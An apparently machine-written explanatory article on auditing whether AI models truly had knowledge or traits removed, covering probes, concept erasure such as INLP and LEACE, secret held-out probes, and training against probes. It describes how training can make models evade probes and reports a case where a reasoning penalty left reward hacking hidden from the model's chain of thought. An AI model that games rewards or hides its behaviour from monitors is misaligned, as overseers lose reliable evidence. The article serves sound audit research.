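# Designing Representation Audits That Survive Developers Optimising Against the Audit

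## What a representation audit tests and how it can be passed wrongly

A representation audit is a third party's check of a claim about what an AI model contains. Developers make such claims when they say they have deleted someone's personal data from a model, removed its knowledge of a dangerous subject or trained away a bad disposition. Rather than relying on the model's answers alone, the auditor examines its weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input).

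Suppose a developer says that its language model no longer contains expert knowledge about a dangerous virus, and gives the model to an outside auditor. The auditor writes 2,000 statements about the virus, half of them true and half false, and records the model's activations for each one at a single point in the middle of the network. The auditor then trains a probe, a small classifier that sorts true statements from false ones using only the activations, on 1,500 of these recordings and tests it on the other 500. The probe gets 90% right on the model from before the removal and 51% on the new one. Guessing would give 50%, plus or minus about four points on a sample of that size, so the auditor reports that the knowledge is gone. The report may be wrong, and the developer may have caused the error unintentionally.

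A language model splits text into small pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every piece has a list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer uses to compute a new list. Each list is a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers also call it the model's representation of the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the interest in these spaces to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". This suggests that gender corresponds to a direction in the space.

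A linear probe depends on directions of this kind. It multiplies each number in the activation vector *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

The probe outputs "true" if *s* is above zero and "false" otherwise. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to classify the training examples as well as possible, without changing the model. The boundary between the two outputs is a flat surface through the space, though a nonlinear probe can have a curved or broken one.

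Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specified data, facts or skills. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) traces part of the demand for it to the European Union's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act, which let people request the removal of their data. Retraining a large model from scratch after every request is often impractical, so developers adjust the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. Trait removal does the same to a disposition, such as toxicity or a hidden goal. It is harder to audit because the auditor needs examples of the trait at work to fit a probe, and a goal that shows only in rare circumstances provides few.

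### Four meanings of "removed"

Software engineers use the word oracle for a procedure that tells a tester whether a program did the right thing. Mazhar and Galhotra point out that testers rarely have a perfect oracle for the property "the model has forgotten Z". They have to rely on indirect evidence, and the word "removed" can then stand for any of four claims:

- The model does not output the information.
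- A given probe cannot read the information from the activations.
- No feasible probe can read it.
- Nobody can recover it, whether by prompting, by further training or by any other practical means.

If nobody can recover the information, the other three claims follow, because an output that contained it or a probe that could read it would be a way to recover it. The other three claims do not imply that the information is unrecoverable.

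A developer can stop a model from outputting the information by training it to decline questions about the virus, but this may leave everything the model computes before the refusal largely unchanged. Information can also persist in subtler ways. Mazhar and Galhotra experimented on small predictors trained on tables of data, which are very different from language models, and used the bluntest form of removal: they retrained each predictor without the column in question. When they removed smoking from a partly synthetic data set on heart disease, two standard methods of scoring each input's importance put its influence close to zero. But when they instead altered smoking in the data, along with whatever smoking affects downstream, the predictions still changed, because blood pressure and body mass index carried much of the same information.

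An auditor who looks at one overall number would miss two other cases. In a data set on drug use, education seemed to matter little overall only because two strong effects on the predicted risk pulled in opposite directions and nearly cancelled. In a data set on income, age looked moderately important across the whole population but was the dominant factor for people under 40.

Whether the smoking result breaks the developer's promise depends on what the developer promised. The developer retrained the predictor without the smoking column, which would fulfil a promise to delete the data but not a promise that smoking would no longer affect anyone's score. The same ambiguity exists for a language model, which may be able to infer a deleted fact from documents that nobody asked to delete.

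A failed probe is weak evidence for a different reason. Suppose two of a model's activation numbers are both +1 for a true statement and both −1 for a false one. A probe that relies on the first number scores 100%. If the developer changes the model so that the first number is always 0, that probe drops to guessing, even though the second number still encodes the answer. Refitting the probe on the changed model would reveal this, and the auditor with the 2,000 statements did refit it. But refitting does not help if the auditor tests for the information in the wrong form.

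Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 example from Nanda and colleagues, in which a model had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes used to classify stones as black or white from the model's activations were right only 62–75% of the time, and an auditor might have concluded that the model did not represent the board well. The researchers then fitted the same kind of probe to whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but a linear probe only weighs and adds, so it cannot combine those two facts to get the colour.

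Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a statement about linear representations has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location in that model, definition of the feature and data set. An auditor can get any of these wrong. Linear probes for sentiment, for instance, do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end, so a probe on the last layer could miss what a probe on a middle layer would find. The choice of test data matters as much. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

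A model may also pass because the probe never worked. Lee and colleagues list a study of two language models in which researchers found linear representations for relations common in training text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Dangerous specialist knowledge is likely to be rare in training text. If a probe cannot find that knowledge in the original model, its failure to find it in the new one is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. This is why the 90% score before removal mattered so much in the virus audit. It came from a positive control, a model known to contain the target.

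No one could try every feasible probe, so failed probes can support the claim that none can read the information but cannot prove it. How much support they give depends on how varied they were, because some features do not lie along a single direction. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, the days of the week form a circle.

Even if the claim were true, it would apply only to activations on the inputs the auditor used. The weights may hold knowledge that the model uses only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and 2,000 ordinary statements would not reveal it. A short round of further training may also restore the knowledge much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Auditors check for this with a relearning test.

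A probe can also wrongly suggest that a model has specialist knowledge. If the auditor had fitted the probe to separate statements about viruses from statements about cooking, it would have succeeded on almost any language model, because the words of the input make the topic obvious. Even a probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones may score somewhat above 50% on a model that was never trained on specialist texts, since general knowledge makes some false statements look implausible. Unless the auditor has a reference model trained without the target data, it is hard to say how high a score is too high.

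### What each side knows, and what a mistake costs

The discussion so far has ignored that the model comes from a developer who wants it to pass. A pass is evidence that the target has been removed only to the extent that a model still holding the target would be less likely to pass. A developer can weaken this evidence by making such a model more likely to pass.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 50 of which still hold the target. The probe misses 20% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the clean models, so 10 models pass wrongly and 45 pass rightly. A model that passes then has an 18% chance of still holding the target, down from 50% before the audit. If the developers adjust their models until 90% of those that still hold the target pass, 45 pass wrongly and 45 rightly, and the chance after a pass is 50% again. The audit result then gives no information about whether a model holds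 the target, even though the probe and its results on clean models have not changed.

How far a developer can optimise against an audit depends first on what it knows about the audit. It may have the probe and be able to run it at will, or it may know only the general method, or only that an audit will take place. Keeping the details from the developer gives limited protection if auditors tend to pick the same published method, because the developer can guess which method they will use.

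Repeated attempts also help the developer. If an uncleaned model has a 5% chance of passing on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 tries. Real tries are not independent, and a developer who receives a score after each one can do better than chance because they can see which changes lowered it.

The tests an auditor can run also depend on their access to the model. With output-only access, the auditor sends inputs and reads answers. They can test whether the model outputs the information and whether prompting can elicit it, but they can't run probes, which need activations. White-box access covers the activations and weights, so the auditor can fit probes and, if the terms allow, carry out a relearning test. There are levels in between, and some outside assessors have worked as embedded staff at the developer. Mazhar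 and Galhotra want tests of unlearning to work on outputs alone, because users can reach many deployed models only through an online interface. They accept that this can make a test less thorough and make it harder to locate the leftover influence.

A false pass exposes the public to whatever the developer was supposed to have removed. It also hurts an honest developer, who will release the model believing it is clean. A false alarm delays a release and may push the developer to remove more from the model, damaging abilities that nobody wanted to lose. If there are too many false alarms, nobody will take the auditor seriously.

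Let C₁ be the loss from a false pass, C₂ the loss from a false alarm, and *q* the auditor's probability that the target remains. Refusing the pass has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is greater than C₂ / (C₁ + C₂). If a false pass is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the auditor should refuse at anything above 10%, so even the 18% in the honest case was too high. Developers and auditors may well disagree about the ratio, because the developer bears the loss from most false alarms, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a false pass.

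### Optimising on purpose and by accident

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A probe's score reflects the knowledge in a model reasonably well as long as nobody is trying to change the score. A developer who wants to lower the score can remove the knowledge, but other changes to the model also lower it, and some may be easier.

A developer can do this deliberately, by training the model until the auditor's probe fails, or in good faith. Suppose an engineering team tries a dozen unlearning recipes, checks each with its own probe and keeps the recipe with the lowest score. If the auditor's probe resembles the team's, the team has selected for models that pass the audit, and the chosen recipe may simply be the one that best hid the knowledge from that kind of probe. Training can have the same effect without anyone choosing. *Reward Optimization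 Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that penalties for detected violations can favour undetected ones. Intent matters for blame and perhaps for fines, but it doesn't change the auditor's readings, so an audit that guards only against deliberate evasion will still pass models that evade it by accident.

Google reported an accident of this sort in October 2026. It involved a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, rather than probes or activations. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, who can check it for signs of trouble, though, as the title indicates, it need not match what the model actually computes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026)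 reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the training run. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

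If those features of the solutions give a fair count of the hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), and hacks that the reasoning did mention fell by only about a tenth. Most of the apparent improvement was a change in wording. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalised run was small, played no part in any production model, and offers no direct evidence about how activations respond to similar pressure. But a representation audit could mislead developers in the same way. The penalty was meant to reduce hacking but was applied to a sign of hacking, and the sign became less common while hacking increased. Google could detect this because it had a second measurement, taken from the solutions themselves, that the penalty had not suppressed.

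### Designs that auditors can use

Several audit designs try to supply such a second measurement or keep the first out of the developer's reach. An auditor can use nonlinear probes, which can pick up information that lies along no single direction. The auditor can also use held-out probes, which the developer does not use to train or select the model, and keep them secret until the model is final. Elicitation uses prompts or a relearning test to try to draw out knowledge or behaviour that the model does not show by default. Another design compares the model with a reference model. Auditors can also practise on test models with a planted hidden trait to find out whether their methods detect it. White-box access lets them choose their own tests on the weights and activations. If neither side wants to reveal its secrets to the other, they can run the test on the model inside a secure enclave,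 which is protected hardware that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read.

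## Nonlinear probes and the limits of linear concept erasure

How much protection a nonlinear probe gives an auditor is easiest to judge from research on concept erasure. Since at least 2016, researchers have worked on removing a writer's gender, race or age from the vectors that a network computes for a text, many of them to stop automated hiring or lending decisions from relying on such attributes. In each case, after one classifier failed to find the attribute, someone tried another, so the experiments are good evidence about what such a failure means. They are poor evidence about unlearning itself, because most of the methods edit the vectors and leave the network's weights alone, and because a writer's gender is a property of the text rather than knowledge that the model holds.

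### Erasing gender and race from text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to turn a tweet into a vector and predict from that vector whether the tweet's mood was positive or negative. Each tweet also had a dialect label, African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a stand-in for race. Half the tweets were in each group, so guessing would score 50%. Although the network was trained only to predict mood, a classifier could recover the dialect label from its vectors 64.5% of the time.

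Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove information about race from the vector by adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict race from the vector, while the network was trained with the opposite signal to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

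A score of 56% is a weak signal about any one author, but the fresh classifier was no more powerful than the adversary, so the adversary's failure was not good evidence of removal. Stronger adversaries reduced the leak only somewhat. With five adversaries at once, a fresh classifier still scored 54.8%, and no setting stopped the leak completely. If a developer reports the score of a probe that took part in training, that score is no better evidence of removal than the adversary's 49.0%.

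Researchers had meanwhile proposed two ways to remove gender from word vectors. A 2016 method takes words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and sets their component along the direction between "he" and "she" to zero. A 2018 method trains the vectors to concentrate gender information in the last number, which users can then delete. Both did well when measured on the he–she direction, which both target. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and sorted their vectors into two clusters without using any labels. The clusters matched gender for 92.5% of the words after the 2016 method and 85.6% after the 2018 one.

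"Lipstick on a Pig" also trained a nonlinear classifier to predict gender from debiased word embeddings, using 1,000 strongly gendered words, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right on 88.9% of them with Hard-Debiased embeddings and 96.5% with GN-GloVe. Debiasing had barely changed which words were close together. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". All the words tested were strongly gendered, and gender is probably harder to recover for ordinary words.

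If removing one direction is not enough, a developer can remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, removed the component of each vector along the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

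They add in a footnote that a nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. An auditor who picked that type as the nonlinear probe would have passed vectors from which a very simple neural network could recover gender 85% of the time.

INLP can also remove more than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that for linear regression it does not generally find the smallest set of directions. Their alternative, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game:

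min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ · P xₙ)

Here *xₙ* is a vector, *yₙ* its label, θ the weights of a linear classifier and P a projection that may remove only a fixed number of directions. R-LACE adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. The set of possible projections is hard to search, so R-LACE also allows weighted averages of projections, which makes the problem tractable.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended the game to nonlinear classifiers. A kernel is a formula for how similar two vectors are, and a classifier that uses these similarities can draw a curved boundary in the original space. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier still identified gender with over 99% accuracy. The researchers could erase gender well enough to defeat classifiers with one chosen kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered it. They concluded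 that exhaustive nonlinear erasure was an open problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead used the gradients of a neural-network probe to decide how to change each vector.

### The equal-means theorem

Linear erasure turned out to have an exact solution. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure, explains why. Let X be the activation vector and Z the class label, with every class having some chance of occurring. Then these three statements are equivalent:

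- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The mean of X is the same in every class: E[X | Z = k] = E[X] for all k.
- Cov(X, Z) = 0, meaning that no activation number has any correlation with the label.

A loss is a penalty for wrong scores, and it is convex if its graph never bends downwards. The logistic loss, which researchers commonly use to fit linear probes, is convex. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty at the average score. If all classes share a mean, the probe therefore does no better than it would by giving every input the same score. But if the means differ, tilting a constant probe slightly towards the difference lowers the logistic loss.

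The theorem tells a developer exactly what to change. *LEACE* derives the edit that makes the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Reading from the right, each part does one step:

- x − E[X] subtracts the average activation vector, so that the data centre on zero.
- W "whitens" the result. It rescales and mixes the numbers until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Formally, it is the pseudoinverse of the square root of X's covariance matrix.
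- P keeps only the directions in the whitened space that correlate with the label, those spanned by W Cov(X, Z). With two classes there is at most one.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts what is left from the original x.

For example, suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers and the two classes are equally common. The first number is always +1 in class A and −1 in class B. The second follows a bell curve around 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. A linear probe that uses the first number is always right. LEACE sets the first number to 0 for every input and leaves the second unchanged, since its mean is already the same in both classes. The two classes now have equal means, so a linear probe fitted with the logistic loss gives the same output for every input.

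The second number still carries information, because values far from zero are more likely to come from class B. The two bell curves cross where x² = 2.25 ln 3, about 1.57 from zero on either side. Classifying values inside that distance as A and values outside it as B is right for 88% of class A and 60% of class B, or 74% overall. A linear probe also given the square of the second number could learn this rule, since the squares average 1 in class A and 9 in class B.

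The example also shows why the words "convex loss" matter, since accuracy is not a convex loss. A rule that answers "B" only when the second number is above 1.57 uses a single flat boundary, yet it is right 62% of the time. No linear probe can beat a constant guess on the loss it is fitted to minimise, but an auditor might still find a flat boundary that beats one on accuracy. "Null It Out", which introduced INLP, defined successful erasure by accuracy rather than convex loss.

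On BERT, an early language model, LEACE reduced linear classifiers of gender to random accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. The researchers also tested LEACE's edit on a simple classifier that used BERT's vectors to guess people's professions from short biographies. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

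Linear erasure can still affect a model's performance, however. The researchers also used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Language models seem to rely heavily on some information that a linear probe can read. The danger for an auditor is assuming that erasure has also removed the information a linear probe cannot read.

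In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information can remain after linear erasure. They applied LEACE to four image models' vectors for photographs of faces, then tried to recover the erased attributes. They scored each attempt by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit the edit scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554 depending on the model, because the class means were no longer exactly equal, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. A linear probe's score of 0.5 on the developer's own fitting data is therefore no evidence that the attribute is gone, because the edit guarantees that score.

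He and colleagues also found a leak that even linear probes could detect given the right context. They took 19,237 chest X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung, and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, the best attack on the vectors alone scored 0.804. The diagnosis alone would have given 0.886, so a common privacy check would have found no extra leak. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attack could still distinguish those with a tube, scoring 0.771, and a linear attack scored 0.606.

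Part of this is unavoidable. He and colleagues proved that when a permitted label and a hidden attribute are correlated, no edit can equalise means both over the whole population and within each group without also destroying the linear signal for the permitted label. Something similar may explain why the gender gap in professions came back after refitting. An auditor who tests only the whole population would miss such leaks, so the audit should also test within relevant groups.

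### When the probe learns the task itself

These results favour stronger probes, but a probe can be too strong. In the virus audit, the activations for each statement still reflect its wording, and the auditor supplies 1,500 statements labelled with the right answers. If several statements concern the same protein, a strong probe may learn facts about that protein from the labels and apply them to the test statements. It would then score well on a model that never knew any virology, and the audit would raise a false alarm.

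In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their control task keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule, such as giving every occurrence of a word the same randomly chosen label. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 80% on the real task and 55% on the control, while a larger one scores 88% and 80%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 8 points, compared with 25 for the smaller probe, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

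In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues replied with an argument from information theory. They argued that when the goal is to measure how much information a representation carries about a property, there is no reason to prefer a weak probe, because every probe gives a lower bound and the most accurate probe gives the best one. They also noted that a network cannot add information about a sentence that the sentence lacks.

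A virologist could work out from the wording of a statement about a virus whether it is true. Activations that preserve the wording therefore also contain that information, whether or not the model has learned any virology. The auditor needs to know whether the model's processing makes the answer easier to extract. Ease of extraction depends on the probe family and the number of labelled examples, and the auditor can only judge it against a baseline, such as a control task or the same probe on a reference model.

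Researchers have mostly chosen nonlinear probe families for convenience. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a choice from two requirements. First, a probe family should not favour one model's internal coordinates over those of another model with identical outputs. The paper proves that, under standard conditions, the final-layer activations of two such models differ only by an affine change, which may rotate, stretch, skew or shift the space. Any score the family can produce in one set of coordinates should therefore be available in the other. Second, the family should have a limited number of adjustable coefficients, to keep it from learning everything itself.

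Polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only sequence of families that meets both requirements. Degree 1 gives linear probes. Degree 2 adds squares and products of activations, which would be enough to detect the difference in spread in the worked example. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor hid two values, each +1 or −1, in vectors of 64 numbers and tested whether probes could tell if the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a degree-2 probe 100%.

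Lee and Kondor ran a more realistic test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, probing for whether a subject and verb agreed in number. They fitted linear probes to each word and combined the scores. A linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755 across three model sizes. A full degree-2 combination reached 0.819 to 0.872 but nearly memorised its training data. A restricted version, built around a single product of two linear scores, reached 0.901 to 0.955. The full version's extra freedom made it worse on new data, so an auditor who uses only the largest family of probes available could miss information that a smaller one would find.

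The proposal gives an auditor a principled reason for choosing a family, but does not guarantee that the family is sufficient. The exact argument about coordinates holds only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers, where auditors often probe, may call for other families. Probes of any fixed degree also miss information that only higher-degree probes can detect. On artificial problems that needed degree *N*, for *N* from 2 to 8, probes of degree *N* − 1 did no better than chance.

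### What a nonlinear audit can certify

A nonlinear probe gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If it clearly beats its baseline on new data, the auditor can report that a probe of that size can extract the information from that layer's activations. This does not prove that the model uses the information. For example, earlier studies found that linear probes read parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11. If the developer promised to remove the information, however, its presence may be enough to fail the audit.

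If the probe fails, the auditor can certify only that probes from a named family, trained on a stated number of examples at stated layers, scored below a stated threshold. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the vector, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. If so, some probe should succeed, though the paper also notes that a vector could in principle hold information in an encrypted form that no feasible probe could decode.

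Even for this limited certificate, the auditor needs the raw activations, preferably recorded by the auditor from the model that the developer will release. If the developer supplies vectors already edited with a method such as LEACE, the audit tests the edit and may reveal nothing about the model.

A degree-2 probe also needs far more labelled data than a linear probe. For a layer with 4,096 activation numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million. The 1,500 training statements in the virus audit were too few to determine that many coefficients, so a full degree-2 probe might fail for lack of data. A version restricted to one product plus a linear part has about 12,000 coefficients, but it still needs thousands of examples or strong limits on the size of the coefficients. A positive control shows whether the data are sufficient.

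The test set also has to be large. With 500 test statements, as in the virus audit, the margin of error is about four points, so the 54.8% leak that survived Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries would be barely distinguishable from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg used 10,000 test tweets, which reduced the margin to about one point.

Finally, the auditor should fix the probe family and the threshold before seeing any results. On INLP's word vectors, one nonlinear classifier scored 85% and another scored at chance, so an auditor who chose between them afterwards could have decided the outcome of the audit. Trying many families without adjusting the threshold makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent probes each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag a clean model. Lowering each probe's rate to 0.5% brings the total back to about 5%, but the probes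 will then miss weaker leaks. The auditor can lodge these choices with a third party without showing them to the developer.

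## Held-out probes kept secret from the developer

An auditor who fixes the probe family and threshold in advance can't adjust them later to change the result, but a developer who learns of these choices can prepare for them. A theorem in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows why some secrecy is necessary. It concerns audits of whether an online platform's model treats groups of people fairly. The auditor has prior expectations of what a good model for the task looks like, and distrusts any model that departs from them. If the platform knows these expectations, and at least one fair model meets them, the platform can present that model and appear both fair and honest.

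A developer cannot train directly against a secret held-out probe. How much this secrecy helps depends on whether training that changes one probe's score also changes the scores of similar probes the developer has never seen.

### The toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, studied this question on Gemma-3-1B, a Google language model with about a billion weights. They used a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version produced hardly any toxic text. They asked the model to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They then fitted linear probes to predict these labels from layer 20 activations, averaged over the whole response. Each probe had its own set of 500 examples.

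They trained the model in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and training made the least toxic of the five more likely and the most toxic less likely. They identified these two responses using either one probe or the average of ten probes. For comparison, a third run used the text classifier instead, without any activations.

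Wehner and Fritz used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, as might happen if a developer used unfiltered text from social media. To limit the damage, they added a penalty that grew with a probe's toxicity score. They compared training with one probe, with ten probes used in turn, and with no penalty.

Wehner and Fritz fitted two further probes to separate examples and did not use them in any of the training. After training, they also fitted two new probes to each changed model's activations. The last three columns below give the AUROC of each kind of probe, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before training, 22–23% of the model's responses were toxic.

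| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no probe | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

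The AUROC figures measure whether the probes still work, and the share of toxic responses measures whether the trait has gone. An auditor checking for trait removal wants the AUROC to stay high, because a probe that can no longer tell toxic responses from harmless ones provides no evidence that the model has improved when it flags nothing.

One of Wehner and Fritz's three conclusions was that the training method mattered. To their surprise, the held-out probes worked better under DPO when probes, rather than the text classifier, had judged the responses. They suggest that training on a probe's preferences favours keeping the features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Under SFT, the penalty acted directly on the activations, and the score of the single probe used in training fell from 0.974 without a penalty to 0.942 with one. The held-out probes' scores fell by only about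 0.01.

They also found that refitted probes generally recovered high accuracy, so toxicity was still linearly readable in the activations, in slightly different directions. They concluded that a collection of probes adds little if the auditor can refit. Training against ten probes instead of one raised the held-out score under DPO from 0.938 to 0.994, but made no real difference under SFT.

The top row of the table does not fit the second conclusion. After training with the text classifier, the refitted probes scored 0.770, well below the older held-out probes. That run had the worst detection of the six, even though it did not involve training against a probe. The training may have damaged the audit by accident, or the result may be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and warn that the results fluctuate. If the AUROC figures come from the same 100 prompts they used to measure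 toxicity, the top row's score depends on about 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of around 0.08.

The experiment is also an easy case for an auditor. The model is small, and toxicity is visible in its outputs, so a text classifier can supply the labels for refitting. A classifier could not do this for a hidden goal. Even for toxicity, Wehner and Fritz could not determine whether DPO had removed the tendency or left it in the activations while making the outputs polite.

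### What the auditor can hide

The held-out probes in this experiment had the same layer, probe family and data source as the probes used in training, and differed only in their examples. An auditor can also hide the layer, the probe family, the random seed used in fitting and the token position where they record activations. For example, they might use the last token of a statement or average over all its tokens.

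Some of these secrets are easy to guess or to make irrelevant. A model with 40 layers gives the auditor only 40 layers to choose from, and a developer can train against many of them at once. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model against probes at 16 layers to make it more honest. If the developer knows that the auditor uses whichever layer works best on the original model, the developer can find that layer too. Keeping the seed secret adds almost no protection for a linear probe fitted in the usual way, because a given set of examples has a single best fit.

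The examples are much harder to guess, provided the auditor writes new ones. If they come from a public data set, the developer can train on the whole set without knowing which part the auditor chose. Different examples also produce quite different probes. Wehner and Fritz compared the directions of ten probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.25, so a developer could not have reconstructed the auditor's probe from their own.

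A developer may not need to reconstruct the secret probe to evade it. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) showed that training can make a model harder to detect even with probes not used in that training. Secrecy makes a false pass harder to arrange, but an auditor who relies on a single secret probe cannot tell whether the developer prepared the model to evade probes in general.

### Old probes and refitted probes

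An auditor might fit a probe to the original model, keep it secret from the developer and apply it unchanged to the new model. The probe can still fail if further training shifts its scores. Suppose harmful responses score +2 on average on the original model and harmless ones −2, and the probe flags anything above zero. If further training lowers every score by 3, the averages fall to −1 and −5. The probe then flags almost nothing, although its scores separate the two groups as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think something like this explains the small losses under SFT, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

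In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B stripped of its tendency to refuse, each against a probe for harmful text. When they kept the probe unchanged, its detections fell to zero, but the models went on complying, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both shifted past the probe's fixed boundary. New linear probes fitted after training could still separate the two, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

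The model in that experiment was trained against the unchanged probe, so a secret one might have done better. Still, an auditor with only an old probe cannot tell whether the information was removed or the activations shifted. Fitting a new probe after the developer has frozen the model avoids this problem. The old probe remains useful for comparison. If it scores near chance and the new probe scores 90%, the auditor knows that the activations have shifted but the information has survived.

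A developer who expects the auditor to refit probes could also refit their own during training. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) expects that auditors can probably fit a new probe to a model trained against a fixed one. But he worries that refitting the probe every 100 steps or so during training would produce models whose activations are hard to read with probes.

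The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In the 2026 paper, when the probes were updated after every training step, harmful behaviour fell substantially and honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a standard test. New linear probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. However, some later layers became harder to read in a variant that replaced the probes each time with new ones fitted from scratch. The runs lasted at most 50 steps, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they do not rule out what Nanda fears from longer training.

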